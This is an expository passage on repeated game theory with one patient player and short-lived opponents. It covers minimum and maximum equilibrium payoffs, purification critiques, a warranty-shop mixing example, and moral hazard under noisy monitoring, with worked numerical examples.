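(1 − δ)u₁(a, β) + δ × v-low + δp(a)(e − v-low),

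and inserting the formula for p(a) reduces this to v-low for every a. She is therefore indifferent among all her actions, including those she is not supposed to take.

In his slides, Manea suggests comparing v-low with the Stackelberg payoff in a Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose quantities at the same time. Suppose production is free, the price is 1 minus total output, and each firm can choose any quantity from 0 to 1. The theorem assumes a finite number of actions, but the construction above also works here. A one-time rival who expects the patient firm to produce q wants to produce (1 − q)/2, so he never produces more than 1/2, and produces that much only if he expects the patient firm to produce nothing. If he produces 1/2, the patient firm's best quantity is 1/4, which earns it 1/16, so v-low is 1/16. The patient firm earns 1/9 in the static equilibrium, and its Stackelberg payoff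 is 1/8.

The patient firm can be held to 1/16 only if it shuts down and earns nothing during the punishment. By the formula, the punishment must end after each idle period with probability 9(1 − δ)/(7δ). At δ = 0.9 this is 1/7, so the firm stays closed for seven periods on average. A patient rival could push the firm's payoff much lower by producing 1 and driving the price to zero.

### The floor without a public draw

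The record-keeping strategies from the product-choice game can also support payoffs between v-low and the static equilibrium payoff, with the punishment profile replacing the good periods, but they may not support v-low itself.

A payoff of exactly v-low leaves no room for adjustment. In the game above, an equilibrium worth exactly 0 must still be worth exactly 0 after she plays U, because she cannot get less than 0 either today or later. After D, it must be worth exactly (1 − δ)/δ to make up for the loss from playing D. At δ = 0.9 that is 1/9, but the record-keeping method then works only for payoffs of at least 0.2. More patience doesn't help, because the payoff required after D shrinks towards 0 as δ rises.

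A simple pair of strategies solves the problem in this game. Player 1 plays U and D with probability 1/2 each in every period. Each opponent looks only at what she did in the previous period. He plays L in the first period and after U. After D, he plays M with probability 1/(2δ) (5/9 when δ = 0.9) and L otherwise.

After U the future is worth 0 to her, and after D it is worth 1/9. If she has just played D, playing U gives her 0.1 × 10/9 = 1/9 today and 0 later. Playing D again gives her 0.1 × 1/9 today and 0.9 × 1/9 later, for the same total of 1/9. If she has just played U, both actions give her 0, as in the earlier equilibrium. Her opponents always face even odds between U and D, so they never lose by following their strategies. This construction works for any δ of at least 1/2.

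### Why should an indifferent opponent look back?

The opponents' behaviour in this last equilibrium is odd. An opponent plays L after one of her actions yesterday and usually M after the other, even though he faces the same odds of D in both cases. He loses nothing by doing this, but he has no reason of his own to do it. The best-known published criticism of such equilibria builds on an idea that John Harsanyi proposed in 1973 to explain why people would randomise at all.

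Pei (2023), in *Lecture 14*, illustrates Harsanyi's idea with two people who want to meet but prefer different places. If they meet at the first place, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. At the second place the payoffs are reversed, and if they miss each other both get 0. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 goes to the first place with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3. Each player's probabilities serve only to keep the other indifferent, which Pei finds a strange explanation of behaviour. Harsanyi gave each player a small random bonus for going to the first place that only that player sees. Each player then strictly prefers one place, and chooses the first if the bonus is large enough. As the bonuses shrink, the probabilities of going there approach 2/3 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2. Game theorists call an equilibrium purifiable if it is the limit of such behaviour.

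Now add small private bonuses to the equilibrium in which opponents look only at player 1's last action, and suppose they can see nothing else. Almost every opponent now strictly prefers L or M, depending on his bonus and on how likely she is to play D. He will respond differently to yesterday's U and yesterday's D only if she is slightly less likely to play D after D than after U. But D lowers her payoff today by 1 whatever he replies, and tomorrow's opponent will see only today's action. So neither her choice nor his depends on what she did yesterday. D then brings her no later reward, so she plays U, opponents play M, and her payoff is close to 2 instead of 0.

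*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes that only one player moves at a time and that everyone, except possibly one long-lived player, can see only a limited way into the past. Under these assumptions, the only purifiable equilibria are Markov equilibria, in which people respond to the past only if it affects current payoffs or options. When players repeat the same game, events in earlier periods affect neither.

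Their example is a chain store that faces a new potential entrant in every period. If he enters, the store can fight him, which costs it money, or accommodate him. Each entrant sees only the previous period. In one equilibrium the store would fight half the time, and entrants stay out unless the store accommodated the last one. The chance of a fight is the same whether or not it did, so entrants again respond to something that makes no difference to them. With small private shocks they stop responding to it, fighting no longer deters anyone, and the store accommodates an entrant in every period.

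Pei explains Bhaskar's earlier version of the argument, in which each generation decides how much of its endowment to give to its predecessors. If people see all earlier choices, they can sustain the efficient gift by ending all gifts after a single failure to give it. If they see only the previous generation's choice, they can still sustain it by randomizing, but once their payoffs have small independent shocks, nobody gives anything.

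### How far the objection reaches

None of this refutes the 1990 theorem, which assumes that players move simultaneously and see the whole past. Bhaskar and colleagues say that their result does not extend to simultaneous moves, where each player can condition on the past because the other does. They cite a folk theorem by Mailath and Olszewski in which players remember only a finite number of periods and always have strict incentives. They add that even the mixed chain-store equilibrium becomes purifiable if entrants have unlimited memory.

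Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already found that unlimited memory matters when moves are simultaneous. They studied mixed equilibria in which players look back one period. For almost all distributions of the shocks, players who still look back only one period cannot approximate these equilibria. If players can use the whole past, every equilibrium in which they always mix over both actions is purifiable. Players can then treat two histories differently today because they will do so again tomorrow, and so on without end.

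So the objection depends on how much people remember. Bhaskar and colleagues think it natural to assume that short-lived players have limited memory, and they doubt that behaviour which depends on the distant past would survive noisy information. The objection is weaker when customers can look up a complete and reliable record.

In this section's game, an equilibrium can also bring player 1's payoff close to the floor without making anyone indifferent. Suppose δ is 0.9. Player 1 plays D and her opponents play L for ten periods, after which everyone plays UM forever. If she plays U during the ten periods, the count restarts. At the start, this plan is worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰ − 1, or about 0.046, to her. Playing U immediately would give her 0 today and a fresh start tomorrow, worth about 0.041, so she strictly prefers D. Her preference for D grows as the reward gets closer. Her opponents strictly prefer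 L when they expect D, and M when they expect U. Small enough private shocks therefore don't change anyone's choice. With an eleventh period of punishment, the plan would be worth less than 0 and she would refuse to begin. At δ = 0.99, the longest punishment she will accept is 109 periods, which makes the plan worth about 0.003.

This is possible because L is a best response to D played with certainty. If the punishing reply is a best response only to a mixture, player 1 has to randomise during the punishment, so she must be indifferent between the actions she mixes.

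Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, gives a test that separates these cases. If players' preferences are even slightly private, a player responds to information only if it affects his own payoffs or helps him predict what others will do. The equilibrium in which opponents look only at her last action fails this test, because that action does not help them predict her next one. The ten-period punishment passes, because each opponent can use the count to predict whether she will play D or U. Barton notes that when everybody knows the whole history, the result excludes only special equilibria, in which players respond to separate pieces of information.

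Barton also wants to keep the equilibria that fail. One can often repair them by letting the information matter slightly to the player who responds to it (for instance, an opponent might like M a little better after seeing D) or by correlating the information with what others will do. Barton also suggests treating the unrepaired equilibria as an outer limit on what can happen in similar games.

Limited memory can have a stronger effect when opponents are also unsure about the patient player's motives. Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, studied a product-choice game in which customers see only recent periods and think the firm may be honest. If their memory is long enough, every purifiable equilibrium with strategies that do not depend on the date gives the firm exactly its Stackelberg payoff, which rules out the low payoffs.

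### How likely is the floor?

The theorem does not explain how player 1 and her one-time opponents would come to expect an equilibrium that gives her the lowest payoff. She has done nothing wrong before the 36-period punishment starts. Her opponents also get 2 instead of the 3 they would get in the static equilibrium. She can't easily avoid the punishment by promising to play U. She wants her opponent to play M whichever action she is about to take, so he has no reason to believe her.

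Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that, with one long-run player, a natural candidate for the solution is the equilibrium she likes best, which would give her v-high rather than v-low. This suggestion is not part of the theorem. Under complete information, she cannot impose her favourite equilibrium on opponents who expect another.

Small doubts do not always favour her either. Weinstein and Yildiz showed in *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* that, in a repeated game, a slight change in what the players believe can make any feasible payoffs the only rationalisable ones, as long as each player gets at least their minmax value. Rationalisable payoffs are those that remain possible when all players are rational and know this about one another. Harsanyi's independent payoff shocks are one kind of small change, and other kinds can select outcomes that his would eliminate.

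Even if nobody plays a floor equilibrium from the start, v-low matters because it is the lowest future payoff that opponents can credibly threaten a patient player with to deter her from an action.

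## A seller who must randomise: the highest payoff

In the product-choice game, the firm earns its highest payoff by playing H in every period, without randomising. Some other sellers have to randomise even when nobody is punishing them, because customers who know exactly what they will get buy something less profitable, or nothing. If customers see only such a seller's actions, the need to randomise limits what she can earn.

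### A shop that lives on warranties

Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a second game. They give it no story, but it roughly fits a shop that sells an appliance with an optional warranty. Each day the seller (player 1) supplies either a shoddy appliance (U) or a sound one (D). The customer, who doesn't know which it is, can buy it with the warranty (L), stay away (M), or buy it without the warranty (R).

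| | Customer: L | Customer: M | Customer: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller: U | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| Seller: D | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

The seller makes her money on warranties, and when a customer buys one, she would rather supply a shoddy appliance. If he buys without the warranty, she earns at most zero, and he loses 100 if the appliance is shoddy.

Let p be the probability the customer assigns to the appliance being sound. Buying with the warranty (L) gives him 2p, staying away (M) gives him 1, and buying without the warranty (R) gives him 3p − 100(1 − p), or 103p − 100. He therefore stays away when p is below 1/2, buys with the warranty when p is between 1/2 and 100/101, and buys without it when p is above 100/101. At each threshold he is indifferent between the replies on either side. The seller wants him to buy with the warranty, so she gets the sale she wants only when he is unsure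 whether the appliance is sound.

The stage game has three Nash equilibria. The first is DR, which gives her 0. In the second, p is 1/2, and the customer buys the warranty with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays away. Both of her actions then give her 4/3. In the third, p is 100/101, and the customer buys the warranty with probability 1/3 and otherwise buys without it. Her payoff is then 2/3.

Her v-low is 0. Playing D never earns her less than 0, and it earns her exactly 0 against R. Since DR is a static equilibrium, customers can hold her to 0 even when she plays her best response.

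To reach v-high, the seller needs the customer to buy the warranty (L) with positive probability, because his other replies give her at most 1. He buys it only if she mixes. Her worse action against L is D, which gives her 2, so v-high is 2. Fudenberg and Levine note that the answer is the same for every p from 1/2 to 100/101.

But if she mixes equally and he buys the warranty, she averages 3. He gets 1, the same as if he stayed away, so buying the warranty (L) is a best response. No other pair of actions in which he best-responds gives her as much.

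If she publicly committed to U, he would stay away, and if she committed to D, he would buy without the warranty, so her pure Stackelberg payoff is 0. Her mixed Stackelberg payoff is 3, because she could commit to a probability of D just above 1/2. Here v-high lies strictly between these two payoffs, whereas in the product-choice game it equals the pure Stackelberg payoff.

### Why no equilibrium gives her more than 2

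For any discount factor, let V be the supremum of the seller's equilibrium payoffs, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Let v be her payoff in an arbitrary equilibrium.

Suppose that today's customer buys the warranty with positive probability. He does that only if she plays both U and D with positive probability, so she must be willing to play D. Her payoff v is therefore what she gets if she plays D today and follows her strategy afterward. D gives her at most 2 today. What follows is again an equilibrium of the same infinitely repeated game, so it is worth at most V. Hence

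v ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δV.

If today's customer never buys the warranty, she gets at most 1 today and the same inequality holds with room to spare. It therefore holds for every equilibrium, and so for the supremum:

V ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δV,

which simplifies to V ≤ 2. Fudenberg and colleagues write the argument as a proof by contradiction, but it relies on the same two facts, that she must be willing to play D and that the future can't be worth more than V.

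If an equilibrium is meant to give her more than 2, the future payoff it requires can grow beyond what she can earn. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the equilibrium gives her 2.5. If she plays D today, she gets 2, which contributes 0.2 to her average payoff. The future must contribute the other 2.3, so it has to be worth 2.3/0.9, or about 2.556. If she plays D again tomorrow, the future after that has to be worth 2.617. The excess over 2 grows by a ninth with every sound appliance. After seven in a row, the future has to be worth 3.045, but she can't average more than 3 against customers who best-respond. If she mixes equally, seven sound appliances in a row have a probability of 1 in 128. At δ = 0.99, it takes 69 in a row to make the required payoff impossible, but such a run can still happen. Periods without a warranty sale don't help, because she earns even less in them and the required payoff grows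 faster.

The same proof works for every stage game, with v-high in place of 2. In any period, the worst action in player 1's support gives her at most v-high. Because she must be willing to play that action, V is at most (1 − δ) × v-high + δV, which means V is at most v-high. The proof assumes only Nash equilibrium, so allowing empty threats would not raise the limit.

### An equilibrium that pays 2

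The customers can give her exactly 2 as follows. She mixes equally and they buy the warranty. After a sound appliance, this continues. After a shoddy one, a public draw moves everyone to the static equilibrium DR, permanently, with probability

(1 − δ)/δ,

which is 1/9 when δ is 0.9. Both actions are then worth 2 to her:

| Her action | Today's part | Part from tomorrow on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
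| D | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 2 |
| U | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.9 × (8/9 × 2 + 1/9 × 0) = 1.6 | 2 |

Her expected loss from the draw equals what she gains today by selling a shoddy appliance. The probability is at most 1 if δ is at least 1/2.

For a general stage game, let β be player 2's action in the profile that defines v-high. After an action a in her support, the players move to the equilibrium worth v-low with probability

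p*(a) = (1 − δ)(u₁(a, β) − v-high) / [δ(v-high − v-low)].

The numerator is how much higher her payoff is from a than from the worst action in her support, so the worst action carries no risk of a move. If she plays an action outside the support, they move for certain, which deters her if she is patient enough.

In the shop, each period has a probability of 1/2 × 1/9, or 1/18, of being the last with warranty sales. These sales continue for 18 periods on average, and the chance that they last for more than 100 is about 1 in 300. They eventually end with probability one, even though nobody has deviated from the equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues remark that "punishment", the standard word for the phase that follows, is therefore misleading.

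The punishment phase accounts for the missing payoff. On average, the warranty phase has two-thirds of the total discounted weight and gives her 3 a period, while the punishment phase has the other third and gives her 0, so her average payoff is 2. At δ = 0.99 the warranty phase lasts 198 periods on average instead of 18, but each period counts for a tenth as much, so the shares stay the same and the later punishment lowers her average payoff by just as much. Customers gain part of what she loses, since they get 3 each in the static equilibrium and only 1 each while she is mixing equally.

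She could make the punishment rarer by supplying sound appliances more often, but that wouldn't raise her overall payoff. If p is 100/101 and δ is 0.9, the warranty phase lasts 909 periods on average, and only about 1 per cent of the weight falls on the punishment. But she earns just 2.02 a period before the punishment, so her overall payoff is again 2. Customers do better, getting almost 2 from each warranty sale, and for any p strictly between the thresholds they strictly prefer to buy the warranty.

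### Short closures instead of a permanent one

A gentler punishment gives her the same payoff. Suppose each shoddy appliance leads to one period of DR, and a public draw adds a second with probability (1 − δ)/δ², which is about 12 per cent at δ = 0.9. Customers then return to buying warranties. This also makes U and D equally good for her, and punishment again takes up a third of the total weight. She is therefore held to 2 even without the severity of a permanent punishment.

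The record-keeping strategies from the product-choice game do this without a draw. Customers buy the warranty while her record is below the normal course for the end of the period, and otherwise everyone plays DR. Here is one possible start, with δ = 0.9 and a target of 2. The first two sales with a warranty that turn out shoddy are in periods 0 and 3:

| Period | Record at start | Normal course at end | Customer buys | Appliance | Record at end |
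|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | with warranty | shoddy | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.380 | without | sound | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.542 | with warranty | sound | 0.562 |
| 3 | 0.562 | 0.688 | with warranty | shoddy | 0.854 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.819 | without | sound | 0.854 |
| 5 | 0.854 | 0.937 | with warranty | | |

A sound appliance sold with a warranty adds exactly as much to her record as the normal course requires. A shoddy one adds twice as much, and she then waits for the normal course to catch up. Her total ends at 2 however her randomisation turns out. If the target were 2.5, a sound appliance would add less than the normal course requires, and a long enough run of them would leave her too far behind to recover.

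### The discount factor must be exactly right

All these equilibria depend on the exact value of δ. Suppose the customers use the probability of 1/9 that suits δ = 0.9, but the seller's discount factor is 0.95. A shoddy appliance is then worth about 1.89 to her, less than the 2 she gets from a sound one, so she always supplies sound ones, and customers who work this out stop buying warranties. If her discount factor is 0.85, a shoddy appliance is worth about 2.11, so she prefers to supply shoddy ones (U) and customers stay away.

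In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study equilibria in which the same strategies are optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors. They prove that when all players are patient and see every action, a player in such an equilibrium can mix only between actions that give her the same payoff in the current period. This is because two streams of expected payoffs that have the same discounted value across a range of discount factors must be equal in every period, including the current one.

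The same reasoning applies to the shop. Customers buy warranties only from a seller who mixes, so U and D would have to give her the same payoff today. That happens only in the two mixed static equilibria, and the better of them gives her 4/3. So strategies that work for every high discount factor can give her at most 4/3, and reaching the theorem's upper limit of 2 requires strategies that fit one particular δ. In the product-choice game, by contrast, the grim trigger gives the firm its full v-high for every δ of at least 1/2.

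### If customers can inspect the coin

The limit of 2 assumes that customers see which appliance she supplied but not how she chose it. Suppose instead that each day she tosses a coin out of the customer's sight, and has to supply a shoddy appliance on heads and a sound one on tails. Everybody can inspect the coin after the sale. Customers buy the warranty as long as every appliance so far has matched the coin, and after the first mismatch everyone plays DR forever.

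Only tails tempts her to cheat. If she supplies the sound appliance, she gets 2 today and an average of 3 from tomorrow on. If she supplies a shoddy one, she gets 4 today and nothing afterward. She prefers to follow the coin when

2(1 − δ) + 3δ ≥ 4(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/5.

On heads, the coin tells her to do what she would like to do anyway. Her payoff in this equilibrium is 3.

The coin helps because customers can punish mismatches between the coin and her choice, rather than punishing every shoddy appliance. Mismatches never occur in equilibrium, so the threat of punishment doesn't lower her payoff. She doesn't have to be indifferent between U and D either, since customers would notice if she departed from the coin. But the coin has to stay hidden until the customer has made his choice. A public draw at the start of the day wouldn't work, because a customer who saw heads would stay away and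 one who saw tails would skip the warranty.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when players can observe mixed actions, a single patient player can earn anything from v-low up to the highest payoff she can get in a profile where the short-run player best-responds. In the shop, that range runs from 0 to 3. The only change from the usual folk theorem is that short-run players are restricted to best responses.

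Earlier work on repeated games often assumed that players could observe mixed actions, or allowed only pure ones. Fudenberg and Maskin thought it more natural to assume that players see only what others actually do. A seller could perhaps let an auditor keep the coin she tosses to choose quality, but few sellers would reveal that they deliberately make half their appliances shoddy. Fudenberg and colleagues mention at the end of their paper that if customers merely suspect she might be committed to choosing high and low quality with equal probability, the effect on her payoff can be the same as if they could inspect the coin.

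### If only the long run counts

She can also earn 3 with unobserved randomisation if she doesn't discount and cares only about her average payoff per period over an infinite future. Her payoffs in any finite number of periods then don't affect that average.

Customers can keep a running balance for her, which starts at zero and changes each period by her payoff minus 3. When the balance is zero or negative, she mixes equally and they buy the warranty. When it is positive, everyone plays DR. A shoddy appliance sold with a warranty raises the balance by 1, a sound one lowers it by 1, and a period of DR lowers it by 3.

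No strategy can give her more than 3 on average. Her balance rises by at most 1 at a time, and only when it isn't already positive, so it never exceeds 1. Her payoffs over 1,000 periods therefore total at most 3,001. If she always supplied shoddy appliances to warranty buyers, she would settle into a cycle of three sales at 4 followed by one period at 0, which also averages 3.

If she mixes equally, as she is supposed to, her balance moves like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin, except that it drops by 3 whenever it reaches 1. These drops happen when the gambler's winnings first reach 1, 4, 7 and so on. In 10,000 tosses, the winnings peak at about 80 on average, so she suffers about 27 periods of DR, which lower her average only to about 2.99. In a million tosses she suffers about 266, and her average is 2.999. With probability one, she faces infinitely many such periods, but their share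 of the total goes to zero.

In other games the balance is harder to follow, because the punishing reply may be random and the size of each step can depend on the whole history. The ordinary law of large numbers assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply here. Fudenberg and colleagues instead use a version for martingales, sequences whose expected next change is always zero given the past. If the steps have a bounded size, the total change divided by the number of periods goes to zero with probability one.

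They apply this idea twice. In punishment periods, her balance cannot rise in expectation whatever she does, so she can't gain on the target in the long run. In the other periods, her balance cannot fall in expectation if she follows her strategy, so bad luck is certain not to leave her short of the target in the long run. The argument covers every payoff above v-low that she could earn with observable mixed actions.

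A referee suggested a different proof, based on the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a random sum strays from its mean. Roy Radner had used this law in 1986 for partnerships in which neither partner sees how hard the other works. Under his strategies, the departure from the expected result needed to start punishment grows over time, so partners who never cheat are punished only finitely many times. Under the running balance in the shop, punishment starts as soon as the seller is ahead at all. This causes many more switches back and forth, but the rule for switching is much simpler.

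### Why the limit jumps

The seller's highest equilibrium payoff is 2 at every discount factor from 1/2 up to but not including 1, so becoming more patient within that range doesn't raise it. When she doesn't discount, it is 3.

To see why, suppose customers use the running balance with a seller whose δ is 0.9999. If she mixes equally, as they expect, her discounted average payoff is about 2.993. If she always plays U against warranty buyers, it is about 2.99995. So she would always play U, and customers who understood this would stay away. A seller who cared only about the long-run average would have no reason to cheat, because both strategies would give her 3.

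The most she can gain by departing from these strategies, judged from the start of the game, is less than 0.01, and it shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. If she ignored gains that small, she could earn nearly 3. But the definition of equilibrium doesn't let her ignore any gain, and customers who know she will take even the smallest one can't treat her as if she mixed equally. The upper limit of 2 therefore depends on exact optimisation as well as on an exact discount factor, and it would be a poor prediction for a very patient seller who didn't think a gain of a few thousandths was worth pursuing.

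Fudenberg and Maskin had already found a jump at δ = 1 in games with only patient players, but only in rather degenerate cases. One is the three-player matching game, where the minimum payoff of 1/4 disappears without discounting and payoffs can be arbitrarily close to 0. With short-run players, the jump occurs in quite ordinary games, whenever player 1's best profile requires her to mix between actions that give her different payoffs.

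### If the customer is patient too

Now suppose the same customer comes back every day and is as patient as the seller. He can guarantee himself 1 by staying away, so any arrangement has to give him more than that. They can openly agree that she will supply shoddy appliances in 49 per cent of periods and sound ones in the rest, and that he will always buy the warranty. She then averages 2.98 and he averages 1.02.

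Nobody randomises in this arrangement. The customer would rather stay away when he knows the appliance is shoddy, and skip the warranty when he knows it is sound. If he is patient enough, he buys the warranty on both kinds of day to protect his future payoffs. By adjusting the proportions of shoddy and sound days, they can bring the seller's payoff as close to 3 as she likes. She has to randomise with one-time customers because none of them would knowingly buy a shoddy appliance to benefit her later dealings with other people.

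Even patient players may have to randomise to punish someone. Fudenberg and Maskin keep a punisher indifferent among his actions by adjusting his later reward. Suppose a punishment lasts ten periods, and a punisher earns 1 more in a period when he uses his favourite action than in one when he uses his least favourite. After the punishment, the other players add up these gains and deduct them, adjusted for the delay, from his reward for taking part.

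He can gain at most 10 over the ten periods, which changes his average payoff by at most 10(1 − δ), or 0.01 when δ is 0.999. A patient player's reward easily exceeds this deduction. For two-player games, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin give the player a small chance of early release after an action that lowers his current payoff, as in the equilibrium that holds a patient player to v-low.

Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the exact payoff in such a punishment doesn't matter as long as it is low enough to deter, so the players have freedom in how they arrange it. The seller with one-time customers lacks this freedom because she must mix for as long as she wants to sell warranties, not just for ten periods whose importance fades as she becomes more patient. When δ is higher, each shoddy appliance counts for less, but more of them fall within the future she cares about.

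## A firm whose effort is seen only through noise

In the games so far, every customer has known exactly what the patient player did before. Restaurant guests rarely know how hard the kitchen worked. They only know whether the meal was good, and even a careful cook sometimes serves a bad one. Economists call the temptation to cut corners when nobody can observe effort "moral hazard". This temptation lowers a patient firm's payoff even if the firm never gives in to it.

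Suppose the firm in the product-choice game runs such a restaurant. After each period everybody sees a good or a bad outcome, which is good with probability p if the firm played H and with a lower probability q if it played L. The payoffs in the table are now averages over good and bad outcomes. Mailath states that the most the firm can earn in equilibrium falls from 2 to

2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

### Paying for bad luck

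Suppose the firm's highest equilibrium payoff, V, is above 1. In the equilibrium that gives the firm V, today's customer must buy h with positive probability. Otherwise the firm would get at most 1 today and at most V afterward, which averages less than V. The customer buys h only if he expects H with probability at least 1/2, so the firm must be willing to play H.

Let G be the firm's continuation payoff after a good outcome and B its continuation payoff after a bad one. Playing H instead of L costs the firm 1 today and raises the probability of a good outcome by p − q. It is worthwhile only if

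δ(p − q)(G − B) ≥ 1 − δ,

so G must exceed B by at least (1 − δ)/[δ(p − q)].

G cannot be more than V, because the game that follows is the original game again. The firm therefore can't get a bonus for a good outcome, only a penalty for a bad one, and a firm that works still has a bad outcome with probability 1 − p. It gets at most 2 today, so

V ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δV − (1 − δ)(1 − p)/(p − q),

which simplifies to V ≤ 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 the limit is 1.875. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 it is about 1.67.

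A patient firm can reach this limit. Take p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. The firm plays H and customers buy h. After a good outcome this continues, and after a bad one a public draw moves everyone to permanent Ll with probability 10/63, or about 16 per cent. The firm is then indifferent between working and shirking:

| Firm's action | Today's part | Chance that trust ends | Part from tomorrow on | Total |
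|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 1/63 | 0.9 × (62/63 × 1.875 + 1/63 × 1) = 1.675 | 1.875 |
| L | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 1/7 | 0.9 × (6/7 × 1.875 + 1/7 × 1) = 1.575 | 1.875 |

The firm works in every period until trust ends, after 63 periods on average. Customers know the equilibrium, so they can tell that the bad meal that ends trust is an accident. They stop trusting the firm anyway, because it would start to shirk if they forgave accidents.

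This arrangement requires δ to be at least 1/(2p − q), which is about 0.59 here and 0.71 when p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. Patience beyond that doesn't raise the payoff. At δ = 0.99, trust lasts 693 periods on average, but the later periods of Ll have an eighth of the total discounted weight, so the firm still loses 0.125.

### Which mistakes are costly

The loss depends on a single number, the ratio of the probability of a bad outcome after L to its probability after H. If this ratio is k = (1 − q)/(1 − p), the loss is 1/(k − 1):

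| p | q | Ratio k | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90 | 1.989 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 1.889 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.875 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | infinite | 2 |

If a bad outcome is at most twice as likely after shirking as after working, the formula gives 1 or less. Then only the static outcome Ll is possible in equilibrium, however patient the firm is.

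The last two rows have the same difference between p and q but opposite results. When p is 1, a firm that works never has a bad outcome, so a bad outcome proves that it shirked. Customers never carry out their threat against a firm that works, and it earns the full 2. In the row with p = 0.5, q is 0, so a good outcome proves that the firm worked. But a firm that works still has a bad outcome half the time, and punishing it that often would cancel everything it could gain from customers' trust.

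For the same reason, reducing bad outcomes when the firm works helps it more than reducing good outcomes when it shirks. Starting from p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, raising p to 0.99 removes more than nine-tenths of the loss, while lowering q to 0 removes about a ninth. As p approaches 1, with q staying below 1, the highest payoff rises back toward 2.

### A linear programme for the highest payoff

Fudenberg and Levine turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in their 1989 working paper, and published it in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (1994). For one long-run player, it works as follows. Choose a mixed action α for player 1 and a best response β to it. Then choose a continuation payoff w(y) for each public outcome y, so as to make v as large as possible under three conditions:

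- every action in the support of α gives player 1 exactly v, counting today's payoff and the expected continuation payoff;
- no other action gives her more than v;
- no w(y) is greater than v.

These conditions are linear in v and the continuation payoffs, so finding the highest v for each α and β is a linear programme. The highest v over all such pairs is the upper limit on player 1's payoff.

The answer doesn't depend on δ. To see this, write each continuation payoff as v minus a fine, measured in units of today's payoff:

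w(y) = v − (1 − δ)f(y)/δ, where f(y) is at least 0.

The first condition then becomes

v = u₁(a, β) − (the expected fine after action a).

For the restaurant with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the best fine is 1.25 after a bad outcome and nothing after a good one. Working gives the restaurant 2 − 0.1 × 1.25, and shirking gives it 3 − 0.9 × 1.25. Both equal 1.875.

When outcomes reveal actions perfectly, each action can have its own fine, and these fines lower the payoff of every action in the support to that of the worst one. The programme then gives v-high. The reverse programme, which uses bonuses instead of fines, gives the lowest payoff.

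Fudenberg and Levine proved that these two numbers bound player 1's payoff for every δ, and that as she becomes more patient, her possible payoffs fill the interval between them if that interval has positive length. Their result also requires that the outcome probabilities after player 1's different actions be linearly independent, which for the restaurant means that p and q differ. It covers perfect public equilibria, in which strategies depend only on what everybody has seen and form a Nash equilibrium after every public history. According to Dellarocas's *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (2003), the 1994 article shows that letting the firm also use its private knowledge of how hard it worked cannot change its possible payoffs if everybody observes the short-run players' actions.

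### When noise must lower the limit

Fudenberg and Levine define a class of games, called moral hazard mixing games, in which noise always hurts. In these games, every outcome is possible after every action of player 1. And whenever player 2 best-responds and a profile gives player 1 exactly v-high on average, she could gain in the short run by deviating. The product-choice game belongs to this class if p is below 1 and q is above 0.

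In such a game, player 1's highest payoff is strictly below v-high. Suppose it weren't. The worst action in her support gives her at most v-high today, and no continuation payoff can exceed v-high. To average v-high, she must therefore get exactly v-high today and after every outcome, since every outcome can occur here. Her future then doesn't depend on the outcome, so she has no reason to avoid the action that pays most today.

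Their example is the shop that lives on warranties. Suppose customers mistake a sound appliance for a shoddy one, or the reverse, with probability ε. An apparently shoddy appliance must then carry a fine of 2/(1 − 2ε) to keep the seller indifferent, and she sometimes pays it for a sound one. Her highest payoff falls from 2 to

2 − 2ε/(1 − 2ε),

which is 1.75 when ε is 10 per cent. At 20 per cent it reaches 4/3, which she can get in a static equilibrium anyway. As the mistakes become rarer, her limit returns to 2. Fudenberg and Levine point out that this happens in general when monitoring becomes nearly perfect.

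### Why patience does not remove the loss

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved that when all the players are patient, the range of payoffs in the limit is the same with noisy outcomes as with observed actions, as long as the outcomes are informative enough to distinguish one player's deviations from another's.

A patient customer might let the restaurant shirk occasionally as a reward for good meals, and receive better treatment after bad ones. These rewards and penalties can offset each other, so the restaurant has a reason to work without losing anything on average. Such rewards are impossible with one-time customers, so a restaurant already at its highest payoff can only lose from today's outcome, and the expected loss is the same in every period of effort.

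*Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) gives an example of how large the difference can be. Player 1 has the same payoffs as the firm in the product-choice game, and her opponent wants to trust her if she works and distrust her if she shirks. A good signal about her has probability 1/2 if she works and 1/4 if she shirks. A bad signal is then only 1.5 times as likely after shirking, so with one-time opponents she could get no more than 1. With a long-term partner and a mediator who advises them both, each player can get arbitrarily close to 2 if both are patient enough.

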